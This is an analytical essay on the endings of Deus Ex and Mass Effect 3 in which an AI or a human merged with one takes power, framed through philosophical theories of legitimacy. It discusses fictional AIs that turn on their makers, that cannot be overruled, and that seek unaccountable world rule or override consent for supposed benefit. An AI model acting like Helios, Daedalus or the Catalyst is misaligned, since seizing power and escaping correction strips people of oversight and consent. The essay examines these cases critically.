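# Choosing AI-governed endings in video games such as Deus Ex and Mass Effect

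## What is the player asked to decide?

Some video games end with a choice about who will hold power over everyone in the story's world, and in a few, one candidate is an artificial intelligence. The best-known examples are *Deus Ex* (2000) and *Mass Effect 3* (2012). In each, the player controls a single hero in a long fight against a far stronger enemy. Near the end, the hero gains the means to stop that enemy. The hero alone then decides who or what will be in charge afterwards.

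In *Deus Ex*, an AI called Helios asks the hero to merge with it and govern the world as a benevolent dictator. In *Mass Effect 3*, an ancient AI called the Catalyst presents several ways to end a war. Control puts the hero's mind in the Catalyst's place at the head of a fleet of machines, and Synthesis turns all organic and synthetic life into a blend of both. These are the main fictional cases of what can be called machine rule, government in which an AI, or a mind merged with one, holds final power over a society. In both games, other characters press their own preferences, but the player makes the choice without a vote.

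*Deus Ex* alone sold a million copies, so many people have played a game in which they accepted or rejected government by a machine. How much that reveals about their politics depends first on what they were choosing.

### The two stories

*Deus Ex*, made by the American studio Ion Storm under the director Warren Spector, is set in 2052, in a world close to collapse. A plague called the Gray Death is spreading, and the vaccine is scarce. The hero, JC Denton, is an agent of a United Nations anti-terrorist force, with unusual abilities from nanotechnology in his body. He starts out hunting a group that steals vaccine shipments, then learns that his own employers serve Majestic 12, the conspirators who deliberately made the plague as a tool of power. Majestic 12 is a breakaway faction of the Illuminati, the secret society of conspiracy theories, which in this story is real and has long steered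 civilisation. Majestic 12's leader, the businessman Bob Page, wants to use an AI to control the world's communications. By the time Denton reaches Page's base, the player has spent most of the game discovering that unelected people secretly run the world.

The Canadian studio BioWare made *Mass Effect 3*, the last part of a trilogy that began in 2007. It takes place in 2186, when humans share the galaxy with many other species. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human soldier, and chooses Shepard's gender, appearance and background. The enemy is the Reapers, a machine fleet that returns every 50,000 years to destroy all advanced civilisations, and the game opens with their invasion of Earth. Shepard travels the galaxy to gather allies while engineers build a weapon, the Crucible, from plans left by an extinct species. Shepard's own crew includes an AI, however, and the Geth, a people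 made up of networked AIs, can become allies or die out, depending on how the player handles their war with the species that built them. BioWare closed in October 2026 after 31 years, according to CTV News' *BioWare, Edmonton's AAA video game studio, closing* (2026), and work on a further *Mass Effect* game stopped with it. No sequel has therefore established which of the endings really happened.

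### How choosing an ending works

A branching story is one whose events differ according to what the player does. *Storyplaying* (Domsch, 2013), a study of narrative in video games, uses the literary theorist Christoph Bode's term "node" for the point where the paths divide. A node is a situation with more than one possible continuation, where each continuation rules out the others. Chemeketa Community College's *Nonlinear Narrative* gives a simple example from an older game, *Phantasy Star III*. Twice, the hero chooses which of two women to marry, and the story then passes to the next generation. These choices create four branches, each with its own ending.

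If every choice has two options and the paths never rejoin, *n* choices produce 2ⁿ storylines, so developers would have to write and build 16 storylines for four choices and more than a million for twenty. *Shoot, Strafe, Soliloquy*, a study of game narratives hosted by the University of Warwick, argues against full branching for this reason and because it would probably leave players with many unsatisfying conclusions. According to the study, *Deus Ex* avoids the problem by combining a "core narrative" that is the same for everyone with a "dynamic narrative" that varies. In one scene, a fellow agent, Navarre, orders Denton to kill a captured enemy leader. The player can go along with the killing, defy the order and keep questioning the prisoner, or kill Navarre. In every case, Denton later turns against his employers and reaches the headquarters of Majestic 12.

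Endings can vary more freely than earlier events because no later scenes have to fit them. Canvas Network's *Kinds of Stories*, a page from a game design course, describes a compromise in which all players go through much the same plot and their decisions change only the outcome. It adds that when decisions made hours earlier determine the ending, players often cannot tell what they did to cause it. *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3* largely avoid this problem by placing an explicit choice at the very end, although in *Mass Effect 3* the military strength that Shepard has gathered also affects the result.

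The game ends after a short closing sequence, so the player never lives under the government they have chosen. Someone who sides with Helios does not see its laws at work or meet a person who objects to them, so they have to judge the offer mostly on what Helios promises.

Choosing a ruler in a game is different from reading about one. A reader can disapprove of a machine king in a novel, but that doesn't affect whether the king reigns. According to Domsch, two proper readings of a conventional novel cannot differ in what is on the page, whereas a player's action changes what appears next. The novel *The French Lieutenant's Woman* and the film *Run Lola Run* each have several endings, but they present them one after another, and the audience can only decide which to prefer. The player of *Deus Ex* has to carry out the decision by moving Denton through the base and doing what the chosen ending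 requires.

The player may also have spent dozens of hours playing the hero by then. In *Mass Effect* that time can span three games, since a saved game from one part carries earlier decisions into the next. This probably makes the choice more serious, but it also means those earlier decisions can influence it. A player who has spent hours making peace with the Geth has a strong reason to avoid Destroy, the ending that wipes out the Reapers and all other synthetic life. A player who let the Geth die has less reason to avoid it, so the two could choose differently even if they held identical opinions about government by machines.

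The player can reload a saved game and try another ending, whereas political choices can almost never be reversed. Someone who watches all three endings of *Deus Ex* in one evening has accepted Helios once and rejected it twice, and only that player knows which of these choices, if any, was a considered judgement.

### Power and the right to rule

Helios could be a capable ruler without being entitled to rule. Philosophers call the right to rule legitimacy, and distinguish it from the power to rule and from skill at ruling. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, state the problem in its most general form by asking why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do.

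The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes political power, de facto authority and legitimate authority. Political power is the ability to make others do what one wants through threats and offers. A ruler with de facto authority also keeps public order and is generally obeyed, on most accounts because enough people believe the ruler has a right to command. A ruler with legitimate authority actually has that right. The Reapers have only power. Page wants power too, and if he succeeded he might in time acquire de facto authority, as many conquerors have, but he would not necessarily have any right to it.

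Social scientists often use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it have a certain belief or faith in it. The difference is easy to miss when the evidence comes from players. If most of them sincerely chose Helios, we would learn something about what people are ready to believe in, but not whether they were right.

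A medical example illustrates the two main answers to what could give a ruler the right to rule. Suppose a highly skilled surgeon operates on a patient who has refused the operation. It goes perfectly, and the patient is healthier than before. Has the surgeon done anything wrong?

Justice Cardozo wrote in a New York case of 1914 that "a surgeon who performs an operation without his patient's consent commits an assault". LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent* treats this as the classic statement of American law on the subject. Good intentions and a good outcome are no defence. *Defining Consent* explains that the key element of the offence is unauthorised touching, so forcing beneficial care on an unwilling patient still counts as battery. The text of the decision, which LSU Law Center reproduces, classes the wrong as trespass and not merely negligence, which means the surgeon had no right to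 operate, however well he did it.

Someone who thinks the surgeon did nothing seriously wrong, because the patient is better off, is appealing to **justification by results**. In politics, this is the view that a ruler is entitled to rule because it governs well. Jeremy Bentham held a version of this view, judging laws by whether they add to the happiness of the citizens. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful version. He argued that an authority is normally justified if people would comply better with the reasons they already have, such as reasons to avoid harming their neighbours, by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. The authority need not be human, so a sufficiently wise AI looks like a strong candidate.

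Someone who sides with the court is closer to **justification by procedure**, the view that a ruler is entitled to rule because of how it gained power and answers for it, for example by consent or election. The classic source is John Locke, who argued that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. The surgeon example fits Locke's view but may be too simple, because a surgeon needs permission from one person, while a government has millions of subjects who disagree. David Hume objected that almost all states began in violence rather than agreement. Many later theories of this kind therefore require something other than everyone's individual consent, usually a fair decision process in which each citizen counts equally. In their purest form, these theories hold that any decision made through such a process is legitimate, whatever its quality.

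Many philosophers, and probably most people who have never read them, hold a mixed view. They think a ruler has to come to power in an acceptable way and also govern tolerably well, and that excelling at one does not make up for failing completely at the other.

Cardozo allowed surgeons to operate without consent only in an emergency, when the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. Denton and Shepard also face emergencies, a plague in *Deus Ex* and an invasion in *Mass Effect 3*, but the exception is narrow. It applies only to patients who cannot answer, and most of the people whose future Denton settles are awake. It also covers a single operation, while Helios is asking for a permanent position.

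### Three different offers

"Letting a machine rule" can mean at least three things, and the two games do not offer the same one.

The plainest arrangement is an AI that rules alone, but neither game presents this as something to choose for its own sake. It is closer to what the hero is trying to end, since the Catalyst has long directed the Reapers by itself. The closest ending is Refuse, which BioWare added in the Extended Cut, a free addition of June 2012 that lengthened and clarified the endings of *Mass Effect 3*. A player who picks Refuse rejects everything the Catalyst proposes, and the Reapers then win. The old arrangement continues, but the player has hardly endorsed it. The choices in these two games therefore provide very little evidence about whether people would accept an AI governing with no human in it.

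Another option is rule by an AI joined to one human. The clear case is the Helios ending, in which Denton and Helios undergo a merger. Their minds join and act as one, and the combined being governs. Page has been trying to merge with Helios himself. His plan and the Helios ending would both give one man and one machine power over everybody, but the man is different. That difference could be decisive for someone who judges a government by its results, because Denton may govern well and Page surely would not. It matters much less on a procedural view, because the public chose neither of them.

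The Control ending also counts as machine rule under the definition above, at least if command of the most powerful fleet in the galaxy amounts to final power over the societies in it. Shepard's mind replaces the Catalyst and does not share power with it, so a machine intelligence of human origin commands the Reapers afterwards. Whether that intelligence is still Shepard in any sense that should reassure people is disputable.

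The last kind of offer is a change to everyone that leaves no separate ruler, and Synthesis is the only example in either game. It is a doubtful case of "rule" because, once the change has happened, the ending does not depend on anyone giving or obeying orders. A person could welcome a future of part-organic, part-synthetic life while detesting the idea of an AI government. Synthesis still belongs in the discussion with the other two kinds because the act that brings it about is as large a use of power over others as either game contains, and it is the ending most like the surgeon's operation. At a machine's suggestion, Shepard alters the body of every living being in the galaxy in a single act, without asking any of them.

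## How does Deus Ex argue for merging with Helios?

Helios does not exist until late in *Deus Ex*, and it makes its offer to JC Denton in the last level. Much of the case for accepting comes earlier, from three older AIs, whose words and treatment of Denton give the player some reason both to trust and to distrust a machine. In the last level, two people propose rival plans, and the player must choose one of the three plans while the advocates are still arguing.

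### The AIs before Helios

Morpheus is the oldest. Morgan Everett, who leads the Illuminati, keeps it in a locked room in his home, disconnected from the network. According to the fan-written Deus Ex Wiki, Everett designed it to search large amounts of data for patterns and, as a parlour trick, let guests ask what it knew about them. It was also the prototype for a worldwide surveillance system. Visiting Morpheus is optional, so a player can reach Helios without hearing it speak.

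Those who do visit hear the most general argument for machine rule in the game. Morpheus makes it in scattered remarks, which come to this:

1. People need someone to observe, understand and judge them.
2. Groups hold together only because individuals want this judgment, so civilisation depends on it.
3. Gods used to satisfy the need, because they were above all beings who watched, judged and punished. Fame, which is observation and judgment by other people, satisfied it later.
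4. Self-aware surveillance systems can satisfy it more completely, because they can watch everyone all the time.
5. People will therefore come to worship these systems.

Morpheus connects this to politics, saying that "God was a dream of good government". On this view, people wanted a ruler who saw and judged everything, and imagined one because they could not build one. Morpheus tells Denton that humanity will soon have its God, "and you will make it with your own hands".

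In the second step, Morpheus replies to Denton, who has just said that Morpheus underestimates people's love of freedom. The reply doesn't refute Denton's point, because people can want both judgment and freedom. They also tend to care who judges them. Someone who longs for the approval of a parent, or of a God who forgives, may get nothing from the attention of a data-mining program. The third step depends on Morpheus's claim that every other feeling people have had towards their gods is secondary, but Morpheus gives no reason for that claim.

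Even if all five steps were right, they would only be a forecast. A machine that people worshipped would be legitimate in Max Weber's sense, because its subjects would believe in it, but that wouldn't settle whether it had any right to rule them.

The player has probably met a cruder form of the argument by then. The fan page *Deus Ex*, which reproduces the game's written texts, includes an essay by Anna Navarre, the agent who orders Denton to kill a prisoner. Navarre wants cameras at every crossroads and computer analysis of every phone call, and claims that constant surveillance makes people free because they can walk alone at night. In a counterexample from a newspaper in the Paris levels, a military robot mistakes three people walking home from a café for terrorists and shoots them dead. The head of the police regrets the deaths but insists that the robots are still effective.

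Everett's notebook raises a different worry. He designed Morpheus, the ancestor of Helios, and keeps it shut in a room in his house, yet he cannot predict what it will do. Morpheus has become moody, and he cannot work out why. He writes that in a system this complex, the effects of tiny disturbances become impossible to measure. Morpheus could explain its behaviour only by simulating itself, which would take a far more complex machine.

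His next design, Daedalus, replaced the United Nations' surveillance network. Everett says a little of its code "runs on every communication device on the planet". (PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision*, a comparison of the endings, attributes this role to Morpheus, but in the game's dialogue it belongs to Daedalus.) Majestic 12 took control of the system and used it to look for terrorists. Daedalus then classified Majestic 12 as a terrorist group and turned against it. When Majestic 12 imprisons Denton, Daedalus attacks the base's systems so he can escape his cell.

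Daedalus applied Majestic 12's own definition of a terrorist to Majestic 12. In a conversation transcribed on the Deus Ex Wiki, Everett calls this "a pattern-matching error", but the classification looks correct, since Majestic 12 is spreading a plague to gain power. Human officials in the story keep serving the conspirators out of ambition or fear, or because they don't know who they really work for. Daedalus's decision is probably the best evidence in the game that a machine could govern more fairly than its owners, and the player has personally benefited from it.

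The episode is also worrying, because Daedalus put two resistance groups on the same list as Majestic 12 and its owners had no way to overrule it. Denton ends up working with people from both groups. When he asks Everett whether he is sure that Daedalus is an ally, Everett answers that what matters is its opposition to Majestic 12. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a weapon in a war but a bad one for choosing a government.

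Bob Page responds with Icarus, a modified copy of Daedalus that is supposed to be easier to control. Icarus hunts Daedalus across the network and taunts Denton. Everett plans a counterattack and has Denton connect Daedalus to the American military networks, but Page has been listening, and when the two AIs meet they fuse into a new one, Helios. Page believes he has won, but Denton's friend Sam Carter says that if parts of Daedalus survive inside Helios, Page's control is probably "less than absolute".

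### Three plans for the world

Carter turns out to be right. By the time Denton reaches Area 51, the secret American base where Page is preparing to merge with Helios, Everett, Helios, and Tracer Tong, an ally from Hong Kong, all want Denton's help. All three want Page stopped, but they disagree about what should happen to the base, because the world's electronic communications pass through it and whoever holds it can watch and censor them.

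Everett wants to kill Page and leave everything else as it is. He and Denton would then rule in secret, as he says the Illuminati always have. When Denton suggests that it is time to end the tyranny for everyone, Everett replies that "there's such a thing as a compassionate conspiracy". In PC Gamer's summary of the case, voters cannot understand how government works, so they elect the most appealing demagogue, while a hidden elite has presided over rising living standards and falling violence. This justifies secret rule by its results. But Page was Everett's protégé and Majestic 12 grew out of the Illuminati, and Everett offers no safeguard against another Page except the compassion of the people in charge.

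Tong wants to destroy the base, and with it global communications. He argues that if Denton kills Page but leaves the communications hub standing, Everett or another of the Illuminati will take it over, because any global network leaves somebody holding "the world in the palm of his hand". Denton objects that this sounds like overkill and that another Stone Age would hardly be an improvement. Tong answers that he means something milder, an age of city-states and craftsmen, with "government on a scale comprehensible to its citizens".

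Tong wants to abolish the position of world ruler, while the other two want to put somebody better in it. He recognizes, as Everett does not, that a tool of total control is dangerous whoever holds it. But his plan would cut off the world's communications during a plague, when hospitals need them most. Small governments also may not be good ones, since a thug might run a city-state with its citizens' full knowledge.

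Helios proposes to keep the hub and use it openly: "With human understanding and network access, we can administrate the world." The word "administrate" suggests that Helios regards government as a technical job. Denton asks which human being is behind this ambition. Helios answers that it should govern because it has no ambition, whereas human beings are controlled by theirs. When Denton defends democracy as a way of making struggles for power peaceful and constructive, Helios replies that people invented checks and balances because they realised they were unfit to govern themselves. It says that people had to arrange themselves into a crude decision-making machine because they lacked computers, and that it is a more advanced machine for the same purpose.

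Helios's argument is better than Everett's because it criticizes everyone, whereas Everett thinks that ordinary people are unfit to rule and that he is the exception. By this point the player has met enough corrupt officials to take the criticism seriously. Helios also explains why democratic institutions exist, and is partly right, since one purpose of separating powers is to stop ambitious people from abusing them.

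The explanation covers only part of what the institutions do. If the only purpose of elections is to reach good decisions, a better method should replace them. But if they also exist to give people a say in how they are governed, a machine that makes better decisions would not serve that purpose. Helios also leaves out that checks and balances limit the damage when the decision-maker is wrong, and a single administrator with no equal would need such limits more than a parliament does.

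The game has no ending in which Denton kills Page, exposes the conspiracy and hands the communications hub to a public body that answers to voters. Everett and Helios reject democracy, and Tong would accept self-government only after destroying most of modern civilisation. A player who picks Helios has therefore chosen it over a secret oligarchy and a technological dark age, but may still think an elected government would be better than all three.

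### What Helios lacks, and why it rejects Page

Helios says it needs network access and human understanding. It lacks network access because Page's engineers have locked the routers that would connect it to the rest of the world. Its need for human understanding is harder to define. *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, nulltheorem's essay comparing Helios with the murderous computer in a Harlan Ellison story, quotes Helios describing its existence so far as isolated and "stagnant". The essay interprets Helios as having enormous capacity but no values of its own, and so no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

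That goes too far, because Helios evidently prefers some outcomes to others. As PC Gamer notes, it has already ordered the police in Hong Kong to clear the roadblocks and outlaw the triads. A better and more modest interpretation is that Helios can pursue order and safety but may not know what these are worth to the people who have to live with them, or what people would refuse to give up in exchange. If so, Helios is admitting that governing well takes more than administrative skill, which makes its offer more attractive than a plain demand for power. But the offer is hard to reconcile with the argument about ambition. If human beings are unfit to rule because of what they want, adding one of them to the government brings back the problem Helios was supposed to solve.

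The case for merging therefore depends heavily on which human merges with Helios, and Helios's own reasons make Page an obvious one to reject. In the game's opening scene, Page looks forward to becoming a king, or better, a god. A scientist's note that Denton can find in Area 51 describes Page as a vengeful God whom the staff made in their own likeness, which seems to fulfill Morpheus's prediction with the wrong man.

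Yet Helios makes its offer without accusing Page of anything, telling Denton, "You are ready. I do not wish to wait for Bob Page." According to a technician's report elsewhere in the base, Page's connection needs another five or six hours of tests, so Denton's main advantage may be that he is available. He may also be physically suitable. In a message from the game's files, reproduced in The Cutting Room Floor's *Conversation Comments*, Page taunts him with having been "a prototype for me". Page apparently had Denton's body built to test technology he meant to use on himself.

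None of this shows that Denton would govern well. He is a soldier, and it is unclear how much experience he has of being human. Laboratory records in the base list an "assigned" birth date 25 years before his "incept date", which suggests that Majestic 12 grew him quickly and gave him false memories. But another message suggests that he spent his childhood at a Swiss school. If the laboratory records are right, Denton has been alive for only a few years, although he is supposed to provide the new ruler's human understanding.

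Players may not see this as a weakness, because they supply the human understanding themselves. Austin Grossman, one of the game's writers, says in *Deus Ex at 20*, Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history, that Denton had to be "a bit of a blank" because the player makes his decisions. Anyone who has spent the game sparing enemies and helping strangers will expect Denton to be a kind ruler. But the people he would rule have never heard of him, or know him only from wanted notices that call him a terrorist.

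### How the player carries out the choice

The decision takes up the whole of the last level. Playthroughline's *Script* (2011), an essay on the series, contrasts this with the prequel *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where the player picks an ending by pressing a button in a single room. In *Deus Ex*, each plan requires its own series of tasks around the base. The Deus Ex Wiki lists them, along with the quotation that appears on screen after each ending:

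| Ending | What the player does | Closing quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Tong's dark age | Cuts off the coolant to the reactors, disables the failsafes and starts a meltdown | Kahlil Gibran: "today we kneel only to truth" |
| Everett's secret rule | Shuts down four blue fusion reactors and throws a switch that kills Page | John Milton: "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven" |
| Merger with Helios | Releases the uplink locks, engages the primary router and goes to Helios | Voltaire: if there were no God, we would have to invent one |

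According to GameBanshee's walkthrough *Merge with Helios AI Ending*, the route to Helios is the easiest. The player finds a door code beside a dead body, gets through an electrified room and opens a security door with a password from Helios. At the routers, the player presses two buttons and logs in to a computer, again with details from Helios. Finally, the player has to go back through the base to reach Helios. Some players may well have merged with Helios just because it was the easiest way to finish the game.

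The player connects Helios to the world with a last login, "icarus", whose password is "panopticon". The panopticon was a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. The philosopher Michel Foucault later used it as a model of how modern societies control people. Sheldon Pacotti, the game's lead writer, told Rock Paper Shotgun that any allusions to Foucault probably came from him.

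Denton gives Helios access to the network before merging with it. If human understanding is what would make Helios a safe ruler, then for several minutes it has the power without that safeguard. Someone worried about the plan would want the merge to happen first.

According to Playthroughline, when the player starts on the tasks for one ending, supporters of the others try to talk Denton out of it over the infolink, a radio built into his head. If the player has skipped Everett's main speech, Everett sends a message saying that Tong is not to be trusted and that, if Denton will "preserve the power apparatus", the two of them can rebuild the planet any way they like. Even Page bargains, offering Denton control of Europe.

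The interruptions make the debate fairer than a single speech before a row of buttons would. The player hears objections to a plan while carrying it out and can still switch to another. But the only speakers are Page and those promoting a plan, and nobody suggests asking the public. The advocates also have unequal chances to persuade. Helios can answer Denton's doubts about democracy in person, while the best case against concentrated power appears in books that a player may never open, such as G. K. Chesterton's novel *The Man Who Was Thursday*. The fan page *Deus Ex* includes an extract in which an anarchist tells the authorities that "the unpardonable sin of the supreme power is that it is supreme," and that he does not curse them for being cruel, or even for being kind.

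Each ending has a short scene. In his last message, Tong talks of starting again in villages and asks Denton, if he is still alive, to come and find the survivors. In the Illuminati ending, Denton and Everett discuss their plans for running the world in secret. Helios tells Denton that "we can choose to lead humanity away from this darkness", a line that the University of Warwick study of game narratives uses as an epigraph. It also tells him, "You will be who you will be", which echoes the name God gives himself when speaking to Moses in Exodus.

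The closing quotations flatter some endings more than others. Gibran's contrasts kneeling to truth with an older obedience to kings and emperors, so it presents Tong's ending as a liberation. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan speaks the words about reigning in hell, which makes the Illuminati ending look like a temptation that Denton has failed to resist. Voltaire's line, used for the Helios ending, is more ambiguous. It comes from a poem that defends belief in God as a bond that holds society together, so it recommends God for being useful, whether or not he exists. That is very close to what Morpheus says, and it fits a game named after the *deus ex machina*, the god from a machine who resolves everything at the end of a play. But someone who distrusts invented gods could just as easily take the line as a warning.

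### What the makers intended

Warren Spector, the game's director, has always declined to say which ending is right. In *Postmortem*, an account of the project from December 2000, he described players as collaborators whom the designers would ask to make choices and live with the consequences. He was blunter in an interview for the game's 25th anniversary. "What I think is the right future for humanity is irrelevant", he says in PC Gamer's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*. He thinks someone who wants to make a statement should make a film or write a book. His colleague Chad Warren similarly told the game's testers in a briefing that the player has the power to set things right and only has to work out what "right" means.

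SF Encyclopedia's *Deus Ex* follows Spector's account, describing the question as one that "has no right answer" and adding that any of the endings could be considered the best. Joshua Wolens, who reported the anniversary interview for PC Gamer, doubts that developers can keep their own outlook out of a game, because it affects the world they depict and the choices they allow.

The game supports Wolens on this point. Spector may not have wanted to steer anyone, but he and his team chose not to include a democratic option and put Satan's words after Everett's victory. Spector also told PC Gamer that he wanted players to act and then "see the state of the world that resulted from their choices", but after the biggest choice in the game, they see less than two minutes of that world.

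Pacotti comes across as less detached. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had always been a very political writer, attracted to social change and revolutions, and that he thought a lot about the reasoning of each character and group. That would explain why all three plans come with real arguments. He gave Helios the sharpest criticism of democracy in the game and gave Denton a decent reply. A writer who wanted the player to reject Helios could have made it a fool or a liar instead.

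The early plans presented the machine much more negatively. In 1997 the project was called *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*, and The Cutting Room Floor's *Prerelease:Deus Ex* reproduces the pitch. It presents a choice between living free in a chaotic world and living safely in an order that someone else has designed. A "soulless machine" is behind all the conspiracies. It offers an end to war, poverty, hunger and disease "at a terrible price", and the player's task is to stop it.

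This machine was an AI called Adam, which lived on a space station named Helios and wanted to rule the world as a dictator. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, the hero could already choose to merge with it. In a later draft, Ada replaced Adam, and the hero had to fight it on the moon. The writers' notes describe Ada as wanting to become "'benevolent' world dictator", with sceptical quotation marks around "benevolent". According to GameBanshee's *The Deleted Scenes of Deus Ex*, the designer Harvey Smith then persuaded Spector to drop the space stations, partly because they would have been hard to build. The finale moved to Area 51, and Daedalus and Helios took over Ada's role.

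The game's developers first conceived the merger as the villain's plan, but the final game offers it as a respectable choice. They kept the goal of benevolent dictatorship and mostly changed how the game presents it. Helios argues its case openly, asks for Denton's cooperation and admits that it lacks something. It is much easier to like than Adam or Ada would have been, though it asks for the same power.

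Spector also wanted a fourth ending, in which Denton would side with Page. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, which cites a recorded playthrough with Spector and a 2001 interview with members of the team, Page would presumably have merged with Helios while Denton killed Everett. The wiki says the developers ran out of time to make this ending, and Pacotti recalls that Spector asked the publisher for three more months and did not get them. Page's offer of Europe is a remnant of the idea.

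That ending would have let players choose between two governments with the same AI, network and unlimited power, one with Denton merged into the AI and the other with Page. Players who accepted Denton's government but rejected Page's would have had to notice how much of their confidence in Helios was confidence in themselves.

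## What do Control and Synthesis offer in Mass Effect 3?

The Catalyst, the AI that offers Control and Synthesis in *Mass Effect 3*, has a long record. It directs the Reapers, which have existed for at least a billion years according to the Mass Effect Wiki, and the player has spent up to three games seeing what they do. Helios has governed hardly anyone when it asks for Denton's help in *Deus Ex*, so the player has to judge it mainly by its arguments.

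Shepard meets the Catalyst in the last minutes of the game. Badly wounded, Shepard reaches the Citadel, the giant space station that the Crucible needs to work, and tries to fire the weapon, but nothing happens. A platform lifts Shepard to the top of the station, where the Catalyst appears in the shape of a small boy whom Shepard could not save on Earth. It explains why the Reapers exist and describes up to three ways to stop them.

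### Why the Catalyst harvests civilisations

Until now the Reapers have looked like plain exterminators. The Catalyst claims that they protect life from the machines people build. In a fan transcript of *Mass Effect 3*, which records the longer conversation from the Extended Cut, its reasoning goes like this:

1. Organic beings build synthetic ones to improve their own lives.
2. These improvements have a limit, and to get past it the makers must let their machines evolve.
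3. Machines that evolve will surpass their makers.
4. Conflict then becomes inevitable, and without interference synthetics would destroy all organic life.
5. The Reapers prevent this by harvesting advanced civilisations and leaving younger ones alone.
6. The harvest preserves what it takes, because each civilisation lives on in the form of a Reaper.

The Catalyst goes from machines surpassing their makers to machines fighting them without saying what they would fight about. Children often surpass their parents without trying to kill them. An advanced AI might compete with people for something both need, or resist being switched off, but people could try to deal with those particular causes. The Catalyst also goes from war to extinction, though one species could lose a war against its machines while others survive elsewhere, including some too early in their development to build machines.

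The blog AmbiGaming Corner (2017) defends the Catalyst's reasoning as "technically correct" and notes that human stories are full of creations that rebel. But those stories reflect people's fears and are hardly evidence of how machines behave.

*Leviathan*, a paid addition from August 2012, supplies better evidence for the Catalyst's claim. In it, Shepard finds survivors of the species that built the Catalyst. They recall that the peoples they once ruled kept building machines that destroyed their makers. The survivors have no reason to side with the Catalyst, which killed most of their kind, so within the story the danger seems to be real. But their account doesn't show that this "always" happens, as the Catalyst claims.

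Even if the danger were certain, the harvest would be a strange remedy. A fleet that can defeat every civilisation in the galaxy could presumably also defeat a rebellious machine army, so the Reapers could wait for one to appear and then destroy it. The Catalyst replies only that it first tried to bring the two sides together and that its efforts always ended in conflict. This may explain why it gave up on mediation, but not why it harvests the people it meant to save.

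The Catalyst answers that the harvest saves people. The Mass Effect Wiki quotes a description of a Reaper as "billions of organic minds, uploaded and conjoined within immortal machine bodies". If that is accurate, the Catalyst is not simply lying when it says that it preserves people. But when Shepard says that people would rather keep their own form, the Catalyst answers that they can't. It treats their refusal as irrelevant, like a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient.

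### The evidence of the geth

The player has already seen one test of the argument. The quarians, who built the geth, attack them during the game to win back their home planet, Rannoch. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the geth turn to the Reapers for help only after this attack, and the upgrades they receive take away their free will. Shepard frees them by destroying the Reaper that controls them. The player can then let the geth wipe out the quarians, let the quarians wipe out the geth or, after enough preparation earlier on, persuade both sides to stop. After a ceasefire, both join the war against the Reapers.

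The critic Shamus Young, in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, cites the geth and EDI, the AI in Shepard's crew, as evidence against the Catalyst. Cerberus, a human-supremacist group, made EDI partly from Reaper technology and kept her under tight restrictions. After those are removed, she begins a romance with the ship's pilot and repeatedly risks her life for her friends. Young concludes that the only AIs in the story that seem to threaten organic life are the ones designed to protect it from AI. He overstates this a little, since some geth fought organics in the first game, though they were following a Reaper.

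The truce on Rannoch is very new, though, and the Catalyst's claim is about the long run. It warns Shepard that even if the Reapers die, the next generation will build synthetics and the chaos will return. Young answers that players would have to ignore what the story has shown them to accept this. That is a fair complaint about storytelling but a weaker argument about machines, because one truce cannot show that makers and machines will live together for thousands of years.

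A worse problem is that the Catalyst destroys the evidence that could prove it wrong. It harvests every civilisation that becomes advanced, so no truce of this kind has ever had the chance to last, and the lack of a lasting one doesn't show that it's impossible.

How convincing the Catalyst sounds therefore depends on what the player did on Rannoch. The player may have watched the geth exterminate the quarians, who created them, or the quarians exterminate the geth. Shepard cannot raise either outcome with the Catalyst. According to Kotaku, the original ending lacked satisfactory ways to question the Catalyst's views, and even in the longer conversation Shepard never mentions the geth.

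### The machine and its makers

The Catalyst's history is the game's own example of machine rule gone wrong. In the transcript *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*, the surviving Leviathans say that they were the first masters of the galaxy and that lesser species served them and paid tribute. When those species' own machines began killing them, the Leviathans mainly noticed the economic loss: "Tribute does not flow from a dead race." They built an AI to solve the problem, with a mandate "to preserve life at any cost".

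The AI studied how civilisations develop. It created an army of pawns that searched the galaxy and collected physical data from living things. Then, without warning, it turned on the Leviathans, slaughtered most of them and made the first Reaper, Harbinger, from their remains. When Shepard asks a Leviathan why its species built the AI after seeing what had happened to others, it replies that they thought of the AI as one more tool. The Leviathan denies that they made a mistake, because the machine "still serves its purpose".

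If the player has finished the *Leviathan* DLC, Shepard can accuse the Catalyst of betraying its makers. The Catalyst answers that its makers were part of the problem they had asked it to solve, and that organic reasoning was too flawed for them to notice.

The machine was working as instructed, but it followed its instructions further than its makers had imagined. A mandate to preserve life does not protect anyone in particular, since life continues as long as something is alive somewhere, and "at any cost" removes whatever limits common sense might have supplied. The Catalyst describes its original job more mildly, as overseeing relations between organics and synthetics and making peace between them. An AI with that job could report that it had failed, but one that must preserve life at any cost has to keep looking for another method.

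The Catalyst governs in the sense that it decides when each civilisation ends and prepares for that from the start, although it passes no laws and leaves each one alone for most of 50,000 years. The Reapers built the Citadel and the mass relays, a network for travelling between stars, so that new species would find them and base their technology on them. The Leviathan says the relays also shorten the time between harvests. Nobody can appeal against the Catalyst's decisions, and its makers evidently kept no means of switching it off. The Catalyst justifies itself entirely by results that it alone judges.

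The example does not show that every ruling machine would behave like this. The Leviathans were tyrants who wanted a tool to protect their income, and people with better motives might have written better instructions. But Control gives the same fleet to a new mind, again with no limits on its use.

### Four ways to end the war

| Ending | What Shepard does | Who dies | Who holds power afterwards |
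|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Shoots a power conduit until it explodes | The Reapers, the geth, EDI, all other synthetics and usually Shepard | The surviving governments |
| Control | Grasps two live electrodes | Shepard, in body | An AI made from Shepard's mind, with the Reapers under its command |
| Synthesis | Jumps into the Crucible's beam | Shepard | No declared ruler, though the Reapers survive |
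| Refuse | Rejects every offer or shoots at the Catalyst | All the advanced civilisations of the time | The Catalyst, until a later civilisation escapes the cycle |

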